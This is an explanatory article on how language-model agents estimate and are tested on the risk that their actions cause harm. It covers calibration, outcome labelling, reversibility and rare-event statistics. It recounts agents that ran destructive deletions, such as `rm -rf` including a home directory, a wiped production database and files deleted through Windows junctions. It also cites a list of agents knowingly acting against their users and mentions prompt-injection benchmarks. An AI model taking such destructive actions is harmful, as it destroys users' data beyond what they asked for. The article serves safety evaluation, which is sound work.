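# How well language-model agents estimate the risk that their own actions cause harm

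## What a harm estimate is and what calibration means

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a payment, sees the result and then chooses the next. Some of these actions cause irreversible harm. To catch them in time, a developer can have the agent state the probability of harm before it acts, and then let the action run, block it or call a person. How well this works depends on how good the estimates are. The agent's estimates are calibrated if harm follows about one in ten of the actions it rates at 10%, three in ten of those it rates at 30%, and so on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to statistical work on forecasters by Brier in 1950 and Dawid in 1982.

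### One cleanup command

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to clean up a project folder. The agent writes the command `rm -rf build/ tmp/ old_runs/`, which deletes three folders and their contents without confirmation. Before the command runs, the software that hosts the agent prompts it for the probability that the command will delete data the user needs. The agent gives 2%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, notes that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can mask operations that destroy data. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted a deletion command that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had run on a user's Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` stands for the user's entire home directory. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a since-deleted Reddit post about an agent that was clearing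 out a test folder containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. The agent reportedly followed them and deleted about 48,000 live files in addition to the roughly 7,300 that were meant to be deleted.

A careful reader can spot the stray `~/` in the first command, but can't detect a junction from the command's text, because the danger depends on the state of the machine. An agent that has not inspected the folder cannot know whether the command will cause harm, so a probability is a better answer than yes or no.

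A harm estimate, then, is the probability an agent gives, before acting, that a stated harm will follow from the action. In symbols:

q = P(H = 1 | a, I)

Here *a* is the action, *I* is the information the agent has when it answers, and *H* is 1 if the stated harm follows and 0 if it does not. The recorded value of *H* is the outcome label. A verbalized estimate is a number the model writes out, while a scored estimate is one researchers compute from the model's token probabilities or internal activations, or with a separate classifier.

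Changing any term changes the question. "Deletes data the user needs" is a different harm from "deletes any file outside the project folder". The agent's information matters just as much. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines a related probability that is conditioned on an "information state", which may include the task description, the code or a partly finished run. An agent that has seen only the cleanup command may reasonably estimate a 2% chance of harm, while one that has listed the folders and found the only copy of a dataset in `old_runs/` should estimate something close to 100%.

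A harm estimate is separate from the agent's confidence that the task will succeed, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent that is 95% confident of finishing the job is not necessarily estimating a 5% chance of harm, because a task can succeed and still cause harm, or fail without causing any. The cleanup can free the disk space the user wanted but destroy the only copy of a dataset. Or it can stop at a permissions error before deleting anything.

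The severity of a harm is separate from its probability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by misnaming folders, and the other occasionally deletes documents permanently from a shared drive. Real losses also differ in severity. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how the agent wiped a database with two and a half years of records while clearing duplicate cloud resources. Amazon's support staff helped restore it within about a day. In the junction case, the deletion reportedly took the repository's stored history too, so the version-control system Git could no longer recover the files. Both agents deleted data that a user needed, and a forecaster might have given both actions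 the same probability of harm beforehand.

A danger label sorts an action into safe or unsafe without giving a probability, so an agent may apply "unsafe" both to a command with a 3% chance of harm and to one with a 60% chance. The label may also reflect whether the action breaks a rule rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check for a caller who is in fact the account holder. "Unsafe" is a fair label for that action, even though it caused no harm.

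### Calibration, discrimination and base rate

No single outcome can show that 2% was wrong. The command either deletes needed data or does not, and an estimate of 2% allows for both. Calibration is a property of many estimates taken together. Following Lin and colleagues, but with harm in place of correctness, an agent is calibrated if

P(H = 1 | q = p) = p

for every value *p* that it uses. To check this, a researcher groups actions with equal or similar estimates and counts how many in each group turned out harmful.

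Take 40 invented cleanup commands, eight of which delete data the user needs. Three agents give estimates for all 40.

| Commands | Harmful | Observed frequency | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The base rate is the share of all actions in a setting that lead to the stated harm, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Real base rates are probably much lower, but a high figure keeps the arithmetic simple. When OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 wiped some users' home directories in 2026, the company described such deletions as extremely rare, according to the news site The Decoder. The base rate depends on the setting as well as the model. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access and turned off its sandbox, which limits the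 files it can touch (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Agent A is calibrated, since each of its three numbers matches the frequency beside it. Agent B is also calibrated, because it gives 20% to all 40 commands and 20% of them are harmful. But B's identical estimates don't help anyone decide which commands to stop. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any forecaster that always reports the base rate.

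Agent B lacks discrimination, the ability to rank harmful actions above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the fraction of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless action in which the harmful one has the higher estimate, with ties counted as half. The example has 8 × 32 = 256 such pairs. Agent A ranks the harmful command higher in 173 of them and ties in 60, so its AUROC is (173 + 30)/256 = 203/256, or about 0.79. Agent B ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

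Agent C's estimates are all a fifth of A's. C ranks the commands in the same order, so its discrimination is also 0.79, but harm is five times as frequent as its estimates imply. Someone who knew this could multiply C's estimates by five to get A's. No such adjustment could make B's estimates separate harmful commands from harmless ones, because B gives every command the same estimate, and the adjusted estimates would also all be the same.

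A reliability diagram plots these results, with the estimate on the horizontal axis, the observed frequency on the vertical axis, and one point for each group of actions. Calibrated estimates lie on the diagonal. Agent A has three points there and Agent B has one, at 20% on both axes. Agent C's points are well above the diagonal, with estimates of 1%, 4% and 10% against observed frequencies of 5%, 20% and 50%. Expected calibration error is a weighted average of the vertical gaps, while the Brier score averages the squared differences between estimates and outcomes. The points are unreliable when groups are small. One more harmful command among the 20 in the first row would double its observed frequency.

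Calibrated estimates for single actions also don't determine the risk of a whole run. Lin and colleagues prove this for the probability of success, using two steps that depend on the same coin toss, and the argument also applies to harm. Suppose an agent issues two delete commands, each with a true 10% chance of destroying needed data. If both depend on one fact, such as whether the user has a backup, the chance that the run does harm is 10%. If the two are independent, it is 19%, and if one harm rules out the other, it is 20%. An estimate of 10% for each command is calibrated in all three cases.

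### Which way the error runs

An agent that is overconfident about success gives estimates that are too high. Kaddour and colleagues measure this as the mean estimate minus the base rate of success, and on a reliability diagram the points fall below the diagonal. An agent that is overconfident about safety gives harm estimates that are too low, so the difference is negative and the points lie above the diagonal, as Agent C's do. Its mean estimate is 4% against a base rate of 20%, a difference of minus 16 percentage points. A reader who mistook C's diagram for a plot of success confidence would conclude that the agent was underconfident.

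Underestimating risk is also worse than overestimating it, because an overestimate leads to a needless check, while an underestimate lets the deletion go ahead. A user willing to accept a 10% risk would let C run all ten commands in the bottom row, and five of them destroy data.

A model that overrates its chance of success does not necessarily underrate harm by a similar amount. Suppose an agent puts its chance of success at 90% when the truth is 60%, and knows exactly how often harm accompanies success and failure. If harm is more common in failures, the agent's harm estimate is too low by 0.3 times the difference between the two harm rates.

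- If one in ten failed runs does harm and successful runs never do, the true chance of harm is 4% and the agent arrives at 1%.
- If harm is equally common in both, the error about success makes no difference.
- If harm comes only from runs that get as far as completing the deletion, and 5% of those do harm, the true figure is 3% and the agent arrives at 4.5%, which is too high.

So a 30-point error in a model's estimate of success can correspond to a 3-point error in its harm estimate, no error, or an error of the opposite sign. The model also may not derive its harm estimate from its success estimate. Evidence about one estimate is therefore a reason to test the other, but little more.

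### How often and how bad

Frequency and severity combine into expected harm. Rabanser and colleagues use a formulation of risk that goes back to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981:

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

A violation means that the agent broke a constraint, for example by deleting or modifying a booking without the customer's consent. The second factor is the average severity among tasks with a violation. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each finished task, checks it against a list of constraints and grades the severity of any errors. A low grade scores 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1.0, and only the worst violation in a task counts. Tasks without violations are left out of the severity average, so they do not lower it.

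Suppose one agent breaks a constraint in 20% of its tasks, always at low severity, and another does so in 5%, always at high severity. Both score 0.05 (0.20 × 0.25 and 0.05 × 1.0), though few people would treat them as interchangeable. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging hides an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The weights are also a judgment. They count one severe violation as equal to four minor ones, but a user with no backups might count it as equal to four hundred.

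The formula describes finished tasks. To apply it to a future action, one can replace the observed frequency with the harm estimate and add up the expected losses from the different harms the action might cause. Suppose the cleanup command has a 2% chance of deleting a file that takes an hour to rebuild, and a 0.1% chance of deleting a dataset that took 200 hours to collect. The expected losses are 0.02 hours and 0.2 hours, so the rarer harm adds ten times as much to the total. An agent that estimated the chance of deleting the dataset at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, both of which look like zero at a glance, would get a total of 0.04 hours instead of 0.22.

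Keeping probability and severity separate until the end makes it possible to check an agent's calibration. If an agent reports a 30% probability for a 2% risk because the loss would be terrible, its estimates won't match the record of outcomes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), on agents that store information from earlier sessions, describes a method that keeps the two separate. The method first estimates the probability that a remembered claim is false and converts it into the probability that a precondition of the action fails. A separate loss term then sets the severity of each kind of failure, such as a message to the wrong recipient. Anyone can check the probabilities against the record without first agreeing on the severities.

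### What different studies measure

Much of the research on agents measures something close to a harm estimate, but not the estimate itself. A result's implications for harm depend on who produced the number, which event it refers to, and when the researchers asked for it.

Kaddour and colleagues study success confidence in three models attempting 100 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second agent running on the same model estimates the probability of success before any work starts, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and once a proposed repair exists. This agent can read files but cannot run the tests. The estimate before any work starts has the same timing as a harm estimate, but it predicts whether the repair will work, not whether harm will follow. Rabanser and colleagues ask for confidence only after the agent has finished, with its whole history in view,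 so their calibration figures apply to estimates made in hindsight. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predict success from the model's internal representations instead of asking the model. This is a scored estimate, but also of success rather than harm.

Studies of guardrails, the checks between an agent and its tools, often use danger labels. *GuardAgent* (2024) compares the yes-or-no verdicts of several guard models with an answer key, for one agent that handles medical records and another that operates websites. This comparison measures accuracy, recall and precision. It can't show whether actions rated at 10% risk cause harm about 10% of the time, because the guard models weren't asked for percentages.

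Other designs train a separate model to produce the number. *NEXUS* (2026) fits a logistic regression to nine features of an agent's plan, such as its length and whether it includes irreversible steps, using 428 synthetic cases for training and testing. Its calibration holds for the mix of safe and unsafe plans in that synthetic set, and it does not show what risk the agent itself would have estimated. *CORA* (2026), a system that operates mobile-phone apps, has a component called the Guardian that scores each proposed action and is trained on yes-or-no records of harm. Because the Guardian pairs a harm score with an outcome label, it is the closest of these designs to the quantity defined above. Unsafe actions are rare, so the training gives harmful cases extra weight, which inflates the raw scores. With a weight of 5, a perfectly fitted model would give an action with a true risk of 2%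 a score of about 9%. The raw score can therefore rank actions, but a later calibration step must match it to observed frequencies of harm.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) study agents that use a world model, a component that predicts what state an action will produce. They run seven models in two safety environments and measure how safely the agents behave, how many tasks they complete and how much computation the forecasts use. This design tests whether forecasts improve behavior, which also depends on whether the agent acts on them, since an agent could correctly predict a deletion and still run the command.

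## Defining harm and establishing what happened

To check a harm estimate, someone has to label the outcome, which requires first deciding what counts as harm. The question "Is this command dangerous?" doesn't define harm, so one person may think of lost files, another of a broken company rule, and a third of a server that fails next week because a script it relied on is gone.

### From "dangerous" to a checkable event

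A checkable event names the harm, the person who suffers it, the time by which it has to show, and the alternative to compare with. For the cleanup command `rm -rf build/ tmp/ old_runs/`, the question could become:

> Within 24 hours of this command, will the user lose at least one file that has no backup, that no program can regenerate, and that would still exist if the agent had not run the command?

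Every part of this definition can change whether an action is labeled harmful. Deleting `build/` doesn't count as harm because a compiler can recreate the files in a minute. A one-day window is long enough to discover a missing file but too short for a leaked password, which a thief may use months later. The final condition excludes losses the agent did not cause, such as files in `tmp/` on a machine that empties that folder every night.

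An inspector can check whether a deleted file had a backup, but only the user knows whether they needed it. Defining harm as the loss of a file without a backup therefore counts the loss of a worthless draft as harm. Asking the user would fix that but miss every loss the user hasn't noticed yet. Whichever definition a researcher picks, the agent has to get the same wording as the person who assigns the labels. Otherwise an agent that is right about "files the user needs" will look miscalibrated against a record of "files without a backup".

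*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a stricter judge, who also flags borderline cases, raises the measured harm rate even if the behavior stays the same. An agent's risk estimate of 2% could therefore be accurate under a lenient labelling rule and too low under a strict one.

One bad action can also set off a chain of effects, and a careless labeller would count each effect separately. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a user's workspace, gives each case one main label, based on the protected asset or permission boundary at stake. It adds a second label only if a separate consequence has its own evidence.

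### Whether the damage can be undone

The answer to the cleanup question depends on whether a backup holds the file, so someone has to decide what counts as recovery before labelling anything. Amazon's staff restored the wiped database, so "records permanently lost" did not happen, but "database unavailable for more than an hour" did.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agent actions into five reversibility classes. The examples below come from the tools they tested.

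| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Viewing staged changes in Git |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Committing changes in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Unstaging changes in Git |
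| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Overwriting database rows with no saved copy |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the full earlier state, the party responsible for the action can already restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. The class therefore depends on the machine as well as the command. Deleting `old_runs/` is R1 if the hosting software has just saved a copy that the agent can restore, and R4 if the folder held the only copy. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts any call it doesn't recognize in R4, and it lowers a call to R1 because of a backup only if the software confirms the backup before the call.

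The availability of an undo command is weak evidence that an action is harmless. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer add a separate paragraph, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file erased the second writer's paragraph in all four versions of the test, while merging the two histories removed only the agent's edit. The restored file should be compared with the file as it would have been without the agent, including other people's changes since the edit. In another test, dropping a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also erased a row that someone had since added to the table. These small, hand-picked tests show that recovery can fail in these ways, but not how often.

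People also disagree about the classes. One of the two researchers reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft registry and 67 were higher, partly because the reviewer made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. The event definition should state those assumptions.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) score reversibility from 0 to 1 instead of using classes. Their system looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed action and scores each step. An exact inverse scores highest, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings it to 0. They note that the score measures recoverability rather than safety. An email to the right person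 is irreversible but harmless, and an outage can cause the loss of a day's work even if the system fully recovers. Reversibility helps define the event and its severity, but it can't replace the harm estimate.

### Where outcome labels come from

The most direct way to label an action as harmful or harmless is to run it in a disposable copy of its environment and inspect the result. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has 212 coding tasks, each with a trap and one prohibited effect, such as a fake credential reaching an outside server. Each task runs in its own isolated, disposable container. Programs, rather than a language model, then check the files, the databases and the server's records. The server's records matter because leaking a password doesn't change the agent's folder.

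An agent can also avoid harm by failing at the task. Feng and colleagues therefore pair each risk task with a harmless counterpart and score safety only on tasks whose counterpart the agent can complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless counterparts and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risk tasks.

That 20.9% is not a base rate for ordinary work, because the designers placed a trap on the path to completing every task and adjusted the tasks to try to make a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fall into it. A copy is also limited to what someone put in it. A container without the Windows junctions from the test-folder incident would have shown a clean deletion.

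Even with a faithful copy, a labeller has to know where to look. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) used the same language model as two judges of finished runs. The trajectory judge read the log of the agent's commands and messages, and the state judge inspected the files and applications the agent left behind. Of the 127 real harms on which both judges reached a verdict, both caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the trajectory judge caught 10, and both missed 18. Counting a run as harmful when either judge flags it catches 86% of these harms, against 60% for the trajectory judge by itself.

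Some of the misses have simple causes. A fixed check that looks in one destination folder finds nothing if the agent saves the stolen file under a different name. In one case the state judge missed a deletion because it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A list of the files made beforehand would have solved this. Requests that describe the action as authorized may also mislead a judge that reads the log. The trajectory judge caught four of six harms without this framing and one of six with it, while the state judge caught all six either way. The sample is too small for statistical significance.

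Wider coverage brings more false alarms. On 86 harmless episodes from OS-Harm, a benchmark of agents that operate a desktop computer, the state judge raised 14 false alarms and the trajectory judge raised 6. The human labels for OS-Harm come from trajectories, so some of the 14 may be harms that the human labellers could not see. A hand audit can catch some of these errors. For *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in project folders, researchers re-examined a random 20% of the runs that a language model had judged and found strong agreement with its labels.

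ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to emulate 311 tools and make up their responses to the agent's calls, instead of running real tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a case took about 15 minutes this way, compared with about eight hours in a real test environment. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be realistic. The other 31.2% is the share of reported failures that reviewers rejected. Li and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but that would be the share of harmless runs that ToolEmu flagged. Emulation creates a more basic problem for measuring calibration, because the "outcome" of an emulated deletion is GPT-4's guess about what the deletion would do. Comparing an agent's estimates with that guess measures whether two models agree.

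Human annotators can label finished records directly. In *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked 569 records of agent interactions as safe or unsafe, judging whether the agent's actions were safe. Visible harm was rare in real agent use, so the team took most records from earlier research, including 414 from InjecAgent, a collection of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The team also deliberately balanced the set, so the share of unsafe records, 52.7%, does not show how often agents cause harm.

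The share of unsafe records in a test set also affects a model's F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged records that really are unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that a program answering "unsafe" to every R-Judge record would get an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower than this, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. When a share π of the records is unsafe, the program scores 2π/(1 + π), so it would score only about 0.04 if 2% were unsafe.

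Expert ratings can substitute for outcomes when none exist. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, asked 50 security professionals and five language models to rate cybersecurity scenarios from 0 to 10. The models consistently gave lower ratings, which the researchers call underestimating the risk. This suggests the models may be overconfident about safety, but the study has no record of what happened in such scenarios, so the experts' ratings could be too high instead. A rating of 7 also doesn't mean a 70% chance of a stated event, so a calibration test would need experts to estimate the probability of the same event as the agent.

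Incident records have the opposite weakness, because they often document harm well but leave out the harmless runs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 24 came from public documents, 2 from companies that shared them anonymously, and 18 from METR's own evaluations, where it selected the most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts. METR cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report more severe incidents.

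The 44 incidents can't be converted to a rate without a count of all comparable runs. The rate would be 0.44% if they came from ten thousand runs, and 10,000 times lower if they came from a hundred million. The list also leaves out accidents, such as a deletion the agent did not foresee. Incident records are more useful for choosing which events to define than for labelling an agent's estimates.

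### How far the benchmarks agree

If all these methods measured the same underlying danger, they would rank models similarly. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether they obey instructions hidden in the material they read, and ODCV-Bench measures whether they break rules to reach a target. The researchers compared the four rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), whereas four unrelated rankings without ties would average 0.25.

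GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 on AgentHarm, where lower is safer, and 1.00 on AgentDojo, the worst possible score. Grok 4.20 had the worst AgentHarm score, 0.74, and the best AgentDojo score, 0.40. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from the tests themselves. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranked them, and GPT-5.4 judged the AgentHarm runs, including its own.

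Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm and also found that the tests ranked them differently. They warn against reading much into small samples. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off against each other (rank correlation −0.64), but with 18 the correlation was +0.02. AgentHarm did agree with StrongREJECT, which counts similar events by testing whether models comply with forbidden requests. Their rank correlation was +0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge.

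Because the benchmarks disagree, an agent whose estimates match one benchmark's labels has shown calibration only for the event that benchmark labels. Wang and colleagues stress that this disagreement does not make any of the benchmarks invalid. According to Li and colleagues, nobody has validated the benchmarks' results against records of incidents in deployment, so there is little basis for choosing one as a stand-in for real harm.

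### Actions that never ran

In deployment, the hosting software or a person blocks some of the actions an agent proposes, so the log contains outcomes only for the actions that were allowed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a term that *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medicine has an older version, in which only patients whom a doctor sends for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. Bail decisions are the standard example, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have failed to appear in court.

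Suppose an agent estimates a 20% risk of data loss for each of 100 commands, and 20 of them would in fact destroy data. A reviewer who can see the folders blocks 15 of the harmful commands and 5 harmless ones. Of the 80 commands that run, 5 destroy data, or about 6%. In a log of the commands that ran, the agent appears to overestimate risk about threefold, although its estimates were perfectly calibrated.

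The result differs if the software blocks on the estimate alone, for example everything above 10%. Among commands with the same estimate, the block then has no connection with harm, so for every estimate *q* up to 10%

P(H = 1 | q, the command ran) = P(H = 1 | q)

and the labels below the threshold are sound. Above it there are none.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the two assumptions generally needed for full recovery. Cases with the same recorded features must be equally likely to be harmful whether or not someone blocked them, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting through. The reviewer who sees the folders violates the first assumption, and the fixed threshold violates the second. One established remedy uses cases where human decision-makers disagree, since some of those get through. But *Learning under selective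 labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that cases everyone screens out never enter the data, so a model trained on the rest has to extrapolate to them. Every reviewer would presumably block `rm -rf ~/`, so a deployment log may contain no outcomes for the most dangerous commands.

An agent's developer can often test a blocked command by running it in a copy of the system, whereas a court cannot rerun a case. This doesn't work for a payment or an email to a real person, where the harm depends on how others respond, so an expert's estimate may be the only label available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting patients' neurological recovery, applies standard measures to patients whose outcome doctors observed and uses expert guesses about the others in a separate evaluation.

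Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs and counted the calls at which the software would have paused. They kept counting after each pause, even though a real refusal might have led the agent to act differently, so they make no claim about how much harm the rules would have prevented.

### How many trials rare harm needs

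If harm is rare, even a complete set of labels may contain none. With a true rate *p* and *N* independent trials, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

A developer who sees no harm in 300 runs can rule out harm rates above 0.99% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing control policies for simulated robots, gives the general formula for any confidence level and reports that about 45 failure-free trials are enough to certify a 5% limit at 90% confidence.

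If N trials produce no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/N. Ruling out a harm rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless trials, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000. Setia and colleagues paid about $0.51 per run for a state judge built on GPT-4.1 and under $0.04 for one built on a DeepSeek model. Labelling 30,000 runs would cost about $15,000 with the first judge or $1,100 with the second, not counting the cost of running the agent.

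The same arithmetic limits calibration tests. If a calibrated agent rates 300 independent actions at a 1% risk of harm each, about three should turn out harmful, but in roughly one test out of twenty, none will. A test with no harmful actions is therefore weak evidence that the agent's 1% estimate was too high.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published results and finds that some count repeated attempts at a single task, which cannot simply be treated as independent trials. If 300 runs consist of 10 tasks with 30 attempts each, and the task alone determines whether harm follows, there are effectively 10 trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. The paper also cautions that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule does not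 establish that no harm occurred. One harmful run in 300 also rounds to 0%.

Running as many trials as is practical doesn't always solve the problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* sets out a theorem that, for any scoring rule and any cap on the number of independent trials, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety if the harm rate is low enough.

### Building a labelled test set

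The procedure below produces labels for testing an agent's harm estimates on the work it actually does.

1. Write down the event before collecting anything, including who must be able to restore the damage and how. Give the agent and the labellers the same wording.
2. Log every action that agents propose in ordinary use, including those that the software blocks or the user refuses. Draw a random sample from this log. Danger scenarios alone can't show whether the agent gives sensible estimates for the thousands of routine commands around each risky one.
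3. Draw a second sample of actions that look risky, and record how likely each action was to enter it, so that a later correction can account for the extra harmful cases.
4. Store the agent's estimate before the action runs, along with everything the agent had seen by then.
5. Save the starting state and make two copies. Run the action in one and leave it out of the other, let scheduled jobs run in both, and compare them when the time limit expires. The second copy shows what would have happened anyway.
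6. Check the files, the records of outside services and the trajectory. Have a person examine every disagreement between these sources, and a random share of the cases on which they agree.
7. Label each action as harm, no harm or unknown. Setia and colleagues likewise treat a judge that never saw the relevant evidence as abstaining. Keep expert guesses about the unknown cases in a separate column.
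8. Report the number of different tasks and users as well as the number of runs, and publish every percentage with its count.

The random sample is used to estimate the base rate, and the risky sample supplies most of the harmful cases needed to test whether the agent rates harmful actions above harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 proposed actions would contain about three harmful ones, which is enough for a rough estimate of the base rate but far too few for that test. Without the random sample, nobody could tell whether an agent that gives a routine `git commit` a 5% risk of harm is being cautious or overestimating the risk by a factor of fifty.

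## Getting a probability out of the agent

Each label in a test set needs a matching estimate. The simplest way to get one is to ask the agent for a percentage. There are at least five other ways, which differ in the resources and access they need and in how they fail.

| Method | Where the number comes from | Access needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The model writes a figure such as "2%" | Text output | Figures are often too confident and bunch at a few values |
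| Verbal category | The model picks a word such as "unlikely", and the developer assigns it a number | Text output | One word covers very different risks |
| Token probabilities | The weight the model puts on "yes" against "no" as its next word | Output probabilities | The number describes the model's wording, which earlier reasoning can push close to 0 or 1 |
| Repeated sampling | The share of repeated answers that come out "yes" | Text output, many times over | A model that repeats one mistake looks certain |
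| Internal probe | A small classifier reads the model's activations | The model's internals and labelled cases | It reproduces whatever the labels recorded, and may fail on unfamiliar tools |
| Judge model | A second model scores the proposed action | Text output of another model | The score may describe severity, and the judge may share the agent's blind spots |

The choice of method depends largely on the developer's access to the model. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that prompting is the only practical method for agents built on models accessed through commercial APIs. Most of these APIs expose neither token probabilities nor activations, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost of every step. The sampling cost matters most for an agent that makes an estimate at every step. A developer who wants estimates only for the few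 deletions in a run can probably afford 20 samples for each.

A developer can read a harm estimate from token probabilities by asking the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cleanup command will delete data the user needs, and looking at the probability the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If "yes" gets 0.03 and "no" gets 0.91, the estimate is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.91), or about 3%. This is the probability that the model writes "yes" rather than "no", which may differ from how often such commands delete needed data.

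Repeated sampling approximates the same quantity by counting how often the model gives each answer. With 20 answers, the estimate can't fall between 0 and 5%. A model that answers "yes" 2% of the time will give no "yes" in about two-thirds of such batches.

The count also depends on the temperature, the setting developers use to control how random the output is. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model tuned for forecasting, each of 296 questions about future events ten times at each of ten temperatures. Up to a temperature of about 1.6, accuracy stayed near 37%, while the share of answers matching the most common one fell from 66% to 30%. As an estimate of the chance of being right, that share was nearly twice the true figure at the lowest temperature and too low at around 1.6. The model's written confidence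 stayed near 50% throughout.

### When a score is not a probability

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that adds up the risk of an agent's steps and intervenes when the total is in danger of exceeding a fixed budget. Part of each step's risk value comes from a judge model, GPT-5 mini, which receives the tool's name and arguments and returns a score. The prompt assigns 0 to 0.3 to safe operations with "minimal potential impact", 0.6 to 0.85 to "risky operations with significant potential consequences", and higher scores to operations with severe impact.

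The words "safe" and "risky" suggest likelihood, but "impact" and "consequences" refer to severity, so the judge has to combine both in one number. Suppose one command will almost certainly delete a single draft the user needs, and another has a 1% chance of wiping the only copy of a customer database. The judge could reasonably score the first 0.2 and the second 0.9, but the probabilities that the user loses a file they need are about 99% and 1%. Rescaling the scores can't fix this if it keeps their order, because the first command should have the higher score.

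When the judge model is switched off, the system uses fixed scores of 0.15, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for its four risk levels, which it assigns mainly by matching keywords. A tool with "delete" in its name gets at least 0.70, whether it deletes a cache or payroll records. These scores are not based on how often such calls have caused harm. The judge's prompt can also include the level that the keywords suggest, so the judge's score isn't always independent of them.

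Pan and colleagues use the score as a cost and don't claim that it is a probability, so it would be a mistake to read 0.7 as a 70% chance of harm. Their whole system works tolerably as a filter. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, it missed 3.9% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless ones, compared with 5.0% and 65.1% for GuardAgent.

### Words for likelihood

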